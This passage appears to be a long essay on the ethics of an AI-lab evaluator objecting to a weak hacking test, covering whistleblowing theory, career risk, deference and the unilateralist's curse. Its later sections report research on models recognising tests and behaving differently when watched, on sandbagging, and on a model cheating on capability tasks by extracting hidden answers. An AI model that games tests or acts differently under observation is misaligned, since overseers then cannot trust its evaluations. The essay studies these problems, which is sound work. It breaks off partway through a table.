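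A better condition would weigh the chance of success against the size of the harm. A one in ten chance of preventing an attack that would shut down several hospitals would give Ruth a strong reason to speak. Under this weaker condition, many more employees would meet the requirements for a duty, and career risk would be the main reason left for excusing them. Davis made the related argument that it is hard to explain under theories like De George's how whistleblowing can be permissible without being required. If serious harm is coming, the evidence is good and speaking might help, it is hard to see what besides career risk could make speaking optional.

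### Whether morality can demand a career

Most people think you must wade into a pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins your shoes, but that you may refuse to give a stranger a kidney even if it could save his life. Ethics Sage includes this limit on sacrifice in the "standard theory" of whistleblowing, which Davis criticised. If losing a career is more like losing a kidney than losing a pair of shoes, going public is admirable but not required.

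Bouville, who worked at a materials research institute in Singapore, argues that people who say an engineer must save lives no matter what she sacrifices are setting a rule for others that they don't follow. He invites readers to sell their houses, cars and other belongings and send the money to starving people. Nobody does this, he says, although anyone could at any time and it would save more lives than any whistleblower has.

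The argument exposes hypocrisy well, but it doesn't quite prove its conclusion, because people might have a duty to give away much more than they do and simply fail to meet it. Still, a rule that almost nobody would accept for themselves is a poor basis for blaming Ruth.

Some versions go too far in the other direction. Ethics Sage also claims that nobody has to do anything that "might harm one's own interests". On that principle, Ruth could avoid bringing up the test in a meeting because it might annoy her manager. Any sensible version needs a threshold somewhere between an unpleasant meeting and a lost career, but nobody can say precisely where it lies.

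Bouville himself would not call Ruth's disclosure supererogatory. He thinks writers on engineering ethics declare whistleblowing a duty and then invent other duties, usually to the engineer's family, to cancel it. He calls this bad faith and would rather that an engineer admit she doesn't want to sacrifice her career. He thinks speaking out is a decision that no rule can settle, so she must make it and answer for it herself. He is right that people can use their families as an excuse, but duties often give way to other duties. If you have promised to meet a friend and your child is rushed to hospital, you should break the promise, even though it gave you a real duty to go.

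The argument from career risk works best for people who would be rescuing others from a harm they played no part in. A bus driver who discovers that his brakes are failing may not keep driving just because his boss might fire him for stopping. He would be endangering people himself, and the limit on what rescuers must give up doesn't cover that. Omar is like a rescuer, but Ruth, whose signature lets the release go ahead, is partly like the driver. A threat to her livelihood might make her less blameworthy for signing in silence, as threats often do, but it would not make doing so permissible. If she has refused to sign and someone else has signed instead, she is closer to a rescuer, and the risk to her career is a much better reason not to go to a newspaper.

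### Whether technical staff must accept more risk than others

The philosopher Kenneth Alpern argued in the early 1980s that engineers must be more willing than most people to make sacrifices. He reasoned that everyone has a duty of care, which includes finding out what harm their actions might do, taking precautions, and accepting some loss to make that harm less likely. People who can contribute to greater harm owe greater care, so engineers owe more than most. He also rejected the excuse that managers make the final decisions, because managers can't approve a dangerous design if engineers refuse to submit one.

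*Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) defends the spirit of De George's approach and denies that engineers have any special duty to put public safety first. It holds that an engineer owes what any other employee in a relevantly similar position would owe. This disagreement with Alpern matters less for AI staff than it may seem, because he bases engineers' extra duty on what they can do, and an unlicensed evaluator who can stop a release has the same power. Both views therefore allow that Ruth owes more than Omar because of her position in the company. The paper also questions whether anyone can give a complete set of conditions for such cases, which is a good reason to treat De George's list as a rule of thumb, as he called it.

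Alpern argues convincingly that engineers have a duty to risk more than other people, but he is vague about how much more. A firefighter accepts more danger than a passer-by because she took a dangerous job and has training, equipment and colleagues to help her. An evaluator who joined a company to write hacking tests may never have agreed to risk her career, and may have no one to support her if she does. Alpern saw this problem and wanted regulators, courts and professional societies to support engineers who refuse, if necessary with boycotts and strikes.

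Other critics question how much Ruth owes her employer. The blog *Small Time Whistleblower*, citing Hoffman and Schwartz's commentary on De George's criteria, *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015), traces the usual limits on whistleblowing to an employee's loyalty to her employer. It argues that a company destroys that loyalty if it can dismiss staff at will and punishes dissent. This gives Ruth a stronger case that she may go public, but it doesn't show that she must, because she could owe the company nothing and still be unable to afford to lose her job.

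### The memo that costs little

Everything De George says about permission and duty concerns going public. He treats telling one's superiors as the first step, and he lists no sacrifices that would excuse an employee from taking it. The argument from career risk also barely applies to a memo. Ruth can write to the owner of the test in an afternoon, and if she would lose nothing worse than that person's goodwill, she can't claim that a duty to write would require her to sacrifice her career.

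However, challenging a mandate internally can still put an employee's career at risk. *The Sound of Silence* (2019), a paper by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner on fear of reprisal among Canadian public servants, drew on focus groups, interviews and earlier research. These suggested that any form of dissent could set off the fear, so the paper covered everyday disagreements with a superior as well as reports of wrongdoing. This is evidence about what employees fear. Their employers may not in fact punish them, but someone deciding whether to send a memo has to go by what she can reasonably expect.

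The wording of the memo can change the risk. Small Time Whistleblower observes that an employee marks herself out once she calls something wrong rather than inefficient or unprofitable. Ruth could write that the test flagged only six of ten dangerous models and that she would like two months to improve it, which is the kind of memo engineers write all the time. If she writes that the company is gambling with people's lives, she may be making the same point, but her manager will probably take it as an accusation. She can reasonably start with the mild version as long as she includes the six-of-ten figure and explains clearly what could go wrong.

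If an employee has seen the company dismiss people for mild memos, the argument from career risk applies even to a mild memo of her own. Otherwise, it does not excuse her saying nothing at all.

### What whistleblowing has cost people

Beri and Baker (2026) give recent figures on the harms whistleblowers face in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They randomly selected thirty cases dated 1970 or later from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent an hour and a half to three hours researching each case in interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover fifteen industries.

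| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career prospects harmed | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career prospects improved | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because the record has gaps. The lower figure counts only events that the sources confirm, and the higher one also counts those that the sources neither confirm nor rule out.

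These numbers are frightening, but Ruth can't use them to work out her own odds. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only people whose reports had some effect, and that their lists favour famous cases. This could bias the figures in either direction. Cruel retaliation makes news, so well-known whistleblowers may have suffered it more often than others. But fame can also rescue a career. Erin Brockovich, who is in the sample, received $2.5 million from the settlement of her case against a power company and went on to work as a clean water activist. Someone who lost her job over a report that everyone ignored would be on neither list. The sample also has only 30 cases, so even if they had been chosen at random, the lower figure for retaliation would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

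Bouville cites a 1999 study by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe with much worse results. Two thirds of the whistleblowers in it lost their jobs or had to retire, and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. Beri and Baker's figure for unjust dismissal is less than half as high, but their newer study may not count forced retirement as dismissal, and the two studies found whistleblowers in different ways. The chance of dismissal is therefore very uncertain, but both studies suggest that serious harm is common enough for Ruth to consider.

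Neither figure measures the career risk of sending a memo. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first raised the problem inside their organisations, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside. The sample therefore contains few people who sent a memo, got an answer and went back to work. Such people seldom become famous, so a list of notable whistleblowers would leave them out.

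Many of the thirty had also doubted that anyone would act on their reports, though the reports did have an effect. Beri and Baker found this doubt in at least 40% of cases, and in as many as 83% if every unclear case is counted. If these people couldn't tell beforehand that speaking out would help, De George's demand for strong evidence of success would have excused many of them from making reports that turned out to matter.

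### What AI staff stand to lose

Beri and Baker expect AI staff to risk a lot by objecting, because the jobs pay so well and the industry is so close-knit. They cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people earn anything like that, but much of the pay at AI companies is equity that usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. Suppose Ruth's company promised her shares worth $2 million over four years and she has worked there for one. If she resigns or the company dismisses her now, she will probably lose the remaining $1.5 million.

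Ruth's shares are worth a huge amount of money, but losing them might not ruin her. The argument that career risk makes objecting a choice is about people who would have to give up their security, their health or a decent life. If Ruth has a paid-off flat and could earn a good salary at a bank, losing the shares would leave her less rich than she had hoped. A cleaner with no savings who reports a blocked fire exit and loses a $30,000 job makes a bigger sacrifice. High pay therefore makes it more tempting not to object, but it doesn't always give staff a better excuse.

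A more serious problem is that only a few companies build the most capable models, and many of the people who run them know one another. An evaluator with a reputation for causing trouble could find that none of these companies will hire her, even if her former employer never punished her. She might still find work at a university, a government institute or an outside testing organisation, though probably for less money and with less access to the newest models.

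Staff from abroad who lose their jobs may have to leave the country. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common visa for foreign specialists, then generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. For someone with children at a local school, leaving could be worse than losing a few hundred thousand dollars in shares. Beri and Baker suggest that officials could grant foreign whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help with investigations.

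Contracts can also make objecting riskier. A confidentiality agreement stops staff from revealing company information, such as the tasks in a hacking test. A non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential. If Ruth resigned while bound by both, she might be unable to tell anyone that she thought the company's tests were poor.

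### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, which most people would regard as pay they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, had left OpenAI that April after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the reports, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees it would not hold them to the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused. If the risk of a large personal loss excuses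 anyone, it would have excused him for signing, which is why his refusal deserves so much credit.

That June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This last request follows much the same order as De George's conditions. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that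 worried them were not yet regulated, a difficulty Ruth shares.

Some of this has changed. In 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its framework not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 now forbids developers from using contracts to prevent certain staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, though it is less clear whether it protects someone who objects to a lawful test. A departing evaluator today is less likely to have to choose between her savings and her right to criticise. But she still loses unvested shares when she leaves, her visa may depend on her job, and the same few companies do most of the hiring.

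### Cost, seniority and savings

Kenyon argues that the duty to blow the whistle should rise with a person's privilege. Managers may judge two employees differently for the same complaint because of their sex, race or religion, and people with long service, senior posts and credibility can speak up more safely. Kenyon mainly wants to ease the burden on people who would suffer most for speaking up. The same reasoning applies to savings and immigration status, which can matter as much at an AI company.

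Suppose Lukas, a junior tester on Ruth's team, discovered the problem with the hacking test. He is on an H-1B visa, has been at the company for eight months and sends money to his parents. If he took his results to a regulator and lost his job, he might have to leave the country within weeks. Ruth has a green card, ten years' experience and enough savings to live on for two years. She would lose far more in shares, but she could recover much more easily. Her objection would also carry more weight with the executives, and she is the one who signs. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of both.

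Lukas still has to tell Ruth his results, because he can do so at almost no risk. She can then put the estimate in a memo under her own name and leave his name out if he wants. She might also ask other senior colleagues to sign the memo, which would make it harder for the company to single anyone out. If the company ignores it, her savings and experience make it harder for her to say that she can't afford to refuse to sign off.

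Employers can change these risks as well. If a company promises in writing that anyone who refuses to certify a test will keep their job and unvested shares, and it has kept that promise before, Ruth risks much less by refusing and has a much weaker excuse for signing.

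## The case for leaving the test to those with authority over it

Suppose Ruth's company has made and kept that promise, so she could refuse to sign without losing anything. Some people would still say that she should run the hacking test as the framework prescribes, report the score honestly and sign the certificate. They may agree that the test is poor, but they think legislators, regulators and executives should decide how much testing a model needs, and that an evaluator who acts on her own judgment is making their decision for them.

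### Florman on how much safety the public wants

Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer who spent his career in construction, wrote several books defending his profession against its critics. *Quotes from the Works of Samuel C. Florman*, a selection from these books, gives the main steps of an argument for leaving the test to those with authority over it. In a passage from *The Civilized Engineer* (1987), Florman writes that engineers can easily design extra safety features into a product; doing so is "merely expensive". He adds that their work would be much easier if the public told them to put safety first whatever the cost, but "the people do not say this."

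If engineers can nearly always make a product safer by spending more, someone has to decide when to stop. The public pays for the extra safety and lives with the remaining danger, so the public, through its laws and officials, has the best claim to decide. Florman doesn't state this conclusion in the passage, but it follows naturally from what he says. An engineer who insists on more safety than the law requires is asking other people to pay for safety they didn't request.

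He also doubted that conscience could replace rules. In *The Introspective Engineer* (1996) he wrote that society will always need courageous technologists, but that "a system that relies upon heroism is neither stable nor efficient". If hospitals are safe from a dangerous model only because Ruth is brave, they are less safe when she is away, whereas a good rule protects them whoever is doing her job. In *The Existential Pleasures of Engineering* (1976) he had warned that engineers who once trusted unthinkingly in "efficiency" and "progress" might come to trust in "social responsibility" the same way.

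Florman trusted government to write the rules. When an Exxon advertisement showed the Statue of Liberty tangled in red tape, he replied that she was "held together by red tape", according to Reason's hostile review, *Acute Analysis, Flawed Prescriptions*.

Staff can accept these arguments and still object to a weak test. Florman counted dissent among the values that science demands of engineers, and he wanted them to join public debates and take on leadership. He would probably have counted Ruth as an engineer, since Technology Liberation Front's *Samuel Florman the Continuing Battle over Technological Progress* (2022) quotes his wish to extend the idea of engineering to "all technological creativity". His position leaves her free to argue for a better test but gives her no special right to decide whether the company uses one.

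### Costs an evaluator doesn't see

Ruth knows more than almost anyone about what the hacking test misses, but she may know very little about how else the company could use the time and people needed to fix it. Suppose she asks for eight testers for two months to raise the test's sensitivity from 60% to 80%. The head of research may know that the same eight people could raise the sensitivity of a biological weapons test from 40% to 90%. He may also know that several hospitals want the new model because it finds flaws in their software before criminals do, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer. The company might therefore be right not to wait, even if every fact in Ruth's memo is correct.

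Legislators have even more to consider. A testing rule that a large developer can meet in a month might take a small one a year, and could leave the market to two or three companies. Unlike Ruth, legislators answer to voters, who can remove them if they get this balance wrong. Florman argued that standards of public health and worker safety rose largely because societies became rich enough to afford them. If so, a rule that requires less than the best available test might reflect what people are willing to pay for rather than carelessness in writing it.

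### A colleague who thinks the test is too strict

Hana, another invented member of Ruth's team, has the opposite complaint. She thinks the hacking test gives the model tools and computing time that hardly any criminal could afford, so it flags models that would be harmless in practice. She is as sincere as Ruth and has worked there just as long.

If sincere conviction entitles Ruth to replace the prescribed test with a harder one, it also entitles Hana to cut the model's computing time until it passes. Most people who admire Ruth would be appalled by Hana. Saying that Ruth is right and Hana is wrong doesn't settle the matter, because each believes she is right. The company needs a standard that doesn't depend on who is on duty, and a written test provides one, even if it is mediocre, until someone with authority changes it.

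Tests can also do damage by being too strict. Florman feared that excessive American regulation in the 1970s would provoke a backlash that eliminated good rules along with unnecessary ones. Executives who have seen a test block several harmless models may be tempted to abandon all of it, including the parts that work.

These are good reasons for both women to run the test as written. They are also good reasons for both to send memos, because an executive who hears from only one of them will have a one-sided idea of the test's flaws.

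### Secrecy and loyalty

A company that keeps its test results secret may be protecting the public as well as its reputation. The tasks in a hacking test give an attacker a list of things to try against a real network, and a list of what the test misses could be even more useful. If the tasks are public, developers may also accidentally train later models on them, which would make those models' scores much less meaningful. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish in order to protect public safety, their own cybersecurity and trade secrets, so readers can't always tell whether a company removed something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

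The danger to the public is a strong reason not to publish the techniques that the test misses, but a weak reason to withhold the test's sensitivity. It is no reason to keep either from executives who are entitled to see everything.

Ruth's confidentiality agreement is a fairly specific promise. Many writers assume that she also owes her company loyalty, which could count against embarrassing it even when no secret is at stake. The philosopher Ronald Duska disagreed. According to Corvino's *Loyalty in business?* (2002), he argued that loyalty belongs only in relationships that call on people to make sacrifices and expect nothing back, and that working for a company isn't one of them. He concluded that companies are not proper objects of loyalty, and that employees don't owe them even a duty of loyalty that weightier duties could override.

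According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, a guide to readings in business ethics, Duska thinks the only conflict whistleblowers face is between what they owe society and what they owe themselves, given the likely reprisals. If he is right, Ruth owes her company nothing that she must weigh against the public's safety, and only the risk to her career could excuse her silence.

Both premises are open to doubt. People are loyal to friends they expect to help them in return, so loyalty doesn't seem to require sacrifice without reward. And some employees do make unrewarded sacrifices, as when a researcher takes a large pay cut because she believes in a laboratory's mission. But even if Duska's argument fails, someone who says Ruth owes loyalty still has to explain what created that obligation. If she pledged loyalty when she joined, the pledge might have created one, but it would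 be hard to derive a duty of silence about a hacking test from a pledge that never said what loyalty involves.

Other philosophers keep the idea of loyalty but deny that it requires silence. Larmer argues that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty. Ewin, in *Corporate Loyalty*, holds that though disloyalty is always a vice, loyalty is not always a virtue, so ethical managers shouldn't seek whatever loyalty they can get. David Soles, whose work the Oxford guide also summarises, distinguishes four concepts of loyalty and concludes that what one owes a company varies with the concept. Lewis (2011), in *Whistleblowing in a changing legal climate*, suggests that employment protection for whistleblowers affects how people should view trust and loyalty at work. It would be odd for a company to call a report disloyal when the legislature has specifically protected it.

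Ruth doesn't need to settle this dispute before she writes to her managers. A company whose model shuts down a hospital will suffer badly for it, so a loyal employee would want the executives to know that their test might not catch such a model. Loyalty could at most be a reason not to go to the press, and the worry about helping attackers is a stronger reason.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even someone who owes the company nothing has a further reason to be careful about going public. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than would be best.

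Suppose Ruth and four colleagues all know which techniques the hacking test misses, and any of them could publish the list. Publication would embarrass the company into improving the test, but it would also help attackers. Its net effect would be harmful, at −10 on a scale where positive numbers are good. None of the five knows the true figure. Their estimates are −25, −18, −10, −5 and +8. The average is exactly right, and four of the five would keep the list private. But the fifth publishes it, so the outcome depends on the least accurate estimate.

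The danger grows with the number of people who could act, even if they are all equally careful. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help, and they err independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n people. This is 10% for one person, 41% for five, and 88% for twenty. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

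The figures are lower if people tend to make the same mistakes. Five colleagues who have all read the same misleading memo are likely to reach the same judgement, right or wrong, so the risk is closer to that of one person acting alone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the journal version of the paper, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Schubert's (2022) encyclopedia entry on the curse, which gives leaks about weapons technologies as an example, lists several ways to follow the principle. The group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, its members can talk before acting, or each can defer to what the others believe or do. Before Ruth calls a journalist, she should find out why her four colleagues haven't. If they know what she knows and still think publication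 would do harm, that is evidence that she has misjudged it.

But their silence is only evidence, because her colleagues may be quiet for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay on the paper, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't bear out their principle. One likely reason is that real people don't care only about the common good. Suppose, to invent a figure, that only one in ten of those who think publication is right would dare to publish, because the others fear for their jobs. The chance that one of the five publishes something harmful then falls from 41% to about 5%. But if publication would do good, and each of the five has a 90% chance of seeing that, the same fear leaves only a 38% chance that anyone publishes. Where retaliation is common, the greater danger may well be that nobody speaks.

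The curse gives Ruth hardly any reason to hold back a memo. If all five colleagues write to the head of research, he has five estimates to compare, and he can ask the one who said +8 what the others have missed. A mistaken memo wastes an hour of his time, but it doesn't release or stop anything, because he still makes the decision. Several memos should help him decide better. Talking to others before acting is one remedy for the curse, and internal challenge is a way to do that.

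A confidential report to a regulator falls between a memo and a leak. Ruth can't take it back, but an official can check it, compare it with other reports and decide not to act. Refusing to sign can produce the curse in reverse. If a release needed five signatures and each signatory independently had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, together they would block about 41% of safe releases. Ruth's company needs only one signature, so it doesn't have this problem.

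### What regulators can't find out for themselves

Leaving a decision to those with authority makes sense only if they understand it. *Facing Facts about the Engineering Profession* (Florman, 2007) counted one engineer among the 540 members of the US Congress. Florman also recalled that the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress independent technical advice since the 1970s, closed in 1995 and no longer received funding. He took comfort that engineers largely ran the federal agencies Congress had created.

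An agency's engineers can't inspect a hacking test as easily as a bridge when a company designed, ran and scored the test on its own computers, using a model nobody else has. An official who wants to know how many dangerous models the test misses has to ask the developer, which at Ruth's company means asking Ruth, or an outside evaluator to whom the developer has given access.

Suppose an official assumes the test has a sensitivity of 95%. She expects five of every hundred dangerous models to pass, but if Ruth is right, forty would. The official may then weigh the interests of hospitals, small companies and taxpayers with great care and still choose badly, because her estimate of the danger is an eighth of what it should be. The official sees costs that Ruth doesn't, but she lacks Ruth's information about the test. If Ruth says nothing out of respect for the official's authority, she makes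 it harder for the official to use that authority well.

Florman's remark about the public has the same weakness. People who know how safe a product is can reasonably decline to pay for more safety, but they haven't made that choice if nobody has told them that the test misses four dangerous models in ten.

His argument also depends on a public process having set the standard. Ruth's company wrote its own framework, so no legislator or regulator chose the hacking test. The people with authority over it are mostly her managers, who have a launch date to meet. Reason's reviewer complained that Florman recounted the success of voluntary standards in American manufacturing and then ignored what private institutions could do for safety. Private standards can be good, but when rival manufacturers agree on one, each has a reason to object if it suits only a competitor. When a company writes a test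 for its own product, no rival is there to object.

Florman's warning about heroism applies here too, though it isn't an argument for silence. If a regulator learns what a test misses only when an employee risks her career to reveal it, the system relies on heroism in the way he disliked. The remedy is to make reporting a test's weaknesses as routine as reporting its score.

### Who decides once someone has heard the objection

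The case for deference therefore supports a narrower claim, that Ruth should tell those with authority over the test what it misses and, once they have heard and answered her, leave the decision to them. She should not then try to get her way by other means, such as secretly running a harder test and reporting its score as the official one, working slowly to force a delay, or publishing the techniques that the test misses because she would have struck a different balance.

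The case for deferring to those in charge of the test depends largely on whether they have considered Ruth's objection. If the head of research replies that the test complies with the framework, he hasn't answered her, since she never said that it didn't. Suppose he replies instead that he accepts her figure, that the company will watch customers' use of the model for signs of hacking, and that a team will start building a better test on Monday. Ruth may think this too little, but he has done his job by considering what she knows alongside things she doesn't.

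He has the authority to decide how the company spends its money and its testers' time, but not to accept a danger on behalf of hospital patients who have never heard of the test. By Florman's own reasoning, that choice belongs to the public. If he refuses to improve the test and also keeps Ruth's figure out of the published risk summary, nobody entitled to speak for those patients has decided whether to accept the danger. Ruth then has good reason to keep pressing to include the figure, and some reason to take it to a regulator in confidence.

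If the regulator already has the figure, understands it and lets the release go ahead, Ruth has a much weaker case for calling a newspaper. She can still decline to sign, because the company can give the certificate to someone else. If she finds next month that the test misses seven dangerous models in ten, she should tell both the regulator and the company, because they made their decision believing it missed four in ten.

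## How sure an insider must be that a test is unreliable

Ruth can expect the head of research to act on her figure only if she can show him why she believes it. The evidence she needs depends on what is wrong with the test. The test might miss dangerous models, or it might measure something other than hacking ability. The model might recognise the test and behave differently. Or the score might depend on a counting method that other competent testers would not have chosen. Researchers have documented all four faults since 2025. None of the cases below involves a legally required test, and most concern benchmarks of what models can do, but developers used some of the results in their own safety decisions.

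### Capable models that score badly

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each problem gives a model a real bug report and the relevant code, and the model passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. The benchmark measures capability, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called the ability to complete software tasks unaided a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework. An overly low score could therefore have made a model look less risky than it was.

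OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description had left out.

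That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A superb programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

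A hacking test can fail in the same way. If the scoring program checks only whether the model copied one file, a model that took over the whole network without copying that file scores zero. Ruth could check for this by reading the attempts the test marked as failures, which might take her a few days.

### Scores that measure something else

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend 15 turns per problem trying to get answers from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem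 description, for some tasks. These findings show that exposure to the problems in training affected the scores, but not by how much.

A programmer who has memorized a test's questions looks more skilled than she is. A model that had learned the questions in a test of dangerous ability would likewise look more dangerous than it is, so the likely result is a false alarm. But if a high score means the model is safe, as in a test that counts how often it refuses harmful requests, the model might look safer than it is. Ruth should work out the direction of the error before she tells anyone that it endangers the public.

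When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that one too, and in July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

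The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken and a model fails fewer than 20% of all tasks, then broken tasks that it passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Models passed some broken tasks partly because the tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The benchmark therefore rejected some good work and accepted some bad work, and nobody could tell from the overall score which error was larger.

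### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied models' awareness of being tested. They edited the reasoning that models wrote out before answering, adding or removing remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that these edits changed how often the models took covert actions. So a low rate of bad behaviour in a test may be partly due to the model's belief that it is being watched.

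Developers often measure whether models recognise tests by counting how often they mention being tested, but that count can fall even as models get better at recognising tests. The UK's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. Anthropic published the institute's figures in the model's system card, its report on how the model was trained and tested. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models whether a given interaction was a test, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%.

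Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour, but didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes stated awareness of being tested as significantly higher than in earlier models, so the trend doesn't run in one direction.

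Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with public weights and found in each an internal signal that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then analysed the model's internal activity with three families of detection methods that had no information about what the symbol meant. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the researchers considered this an easy case.

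Researchers also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and a model can do one without the others. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which models often behaved more safely when they said they were being tested, and other work in which adding or removing such statements changed open models' answers little or not at all.

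Most of these results concern conduct, whereas Ruth's test measures ability. To distort the result, a model would have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, recounts that Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities and had a researcher read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring, though the check would have missed a model that failed on purpose and left no trace in the transcript. Ruth has good grounds to ask about evaluation awareness, but at present she could hardly prove that it changed a particular score.

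### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR chose to count the attempts that involved cheating.

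| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair, because the model hasn't done the task. But finding a hidden answer shows some skill, which is a reason to count the attempt as a success, and a person worried about hacking might be more alarmed by the cheating than by an honest solution. Excluding the attempts avoids the question but discards the data from several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to bathroom scales that show 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

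METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models in software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

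Like the SWE-bench benchmarks, METR's tasks measure capability, and no law required the test. But suppose a company's framework set its danger threshold at 40 hours and told testers to count cheating as failure. An evaluator could follow that rule, truthfully report 11.3 hours and pass the model, even though either of the other ways of counting would have put the model above the threshold. She would then be in much the same position as Ruth.

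### What a pass is worth

How much Ruth can learn from a pass depends on the test's sensitivity, how common dangerous models are, and how often the test flags safe ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and the test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe ones. Then 855 safe models pass, along with any dangerous ones the test misses.

| Sensitivity | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Share of passes that are dangerous |
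|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
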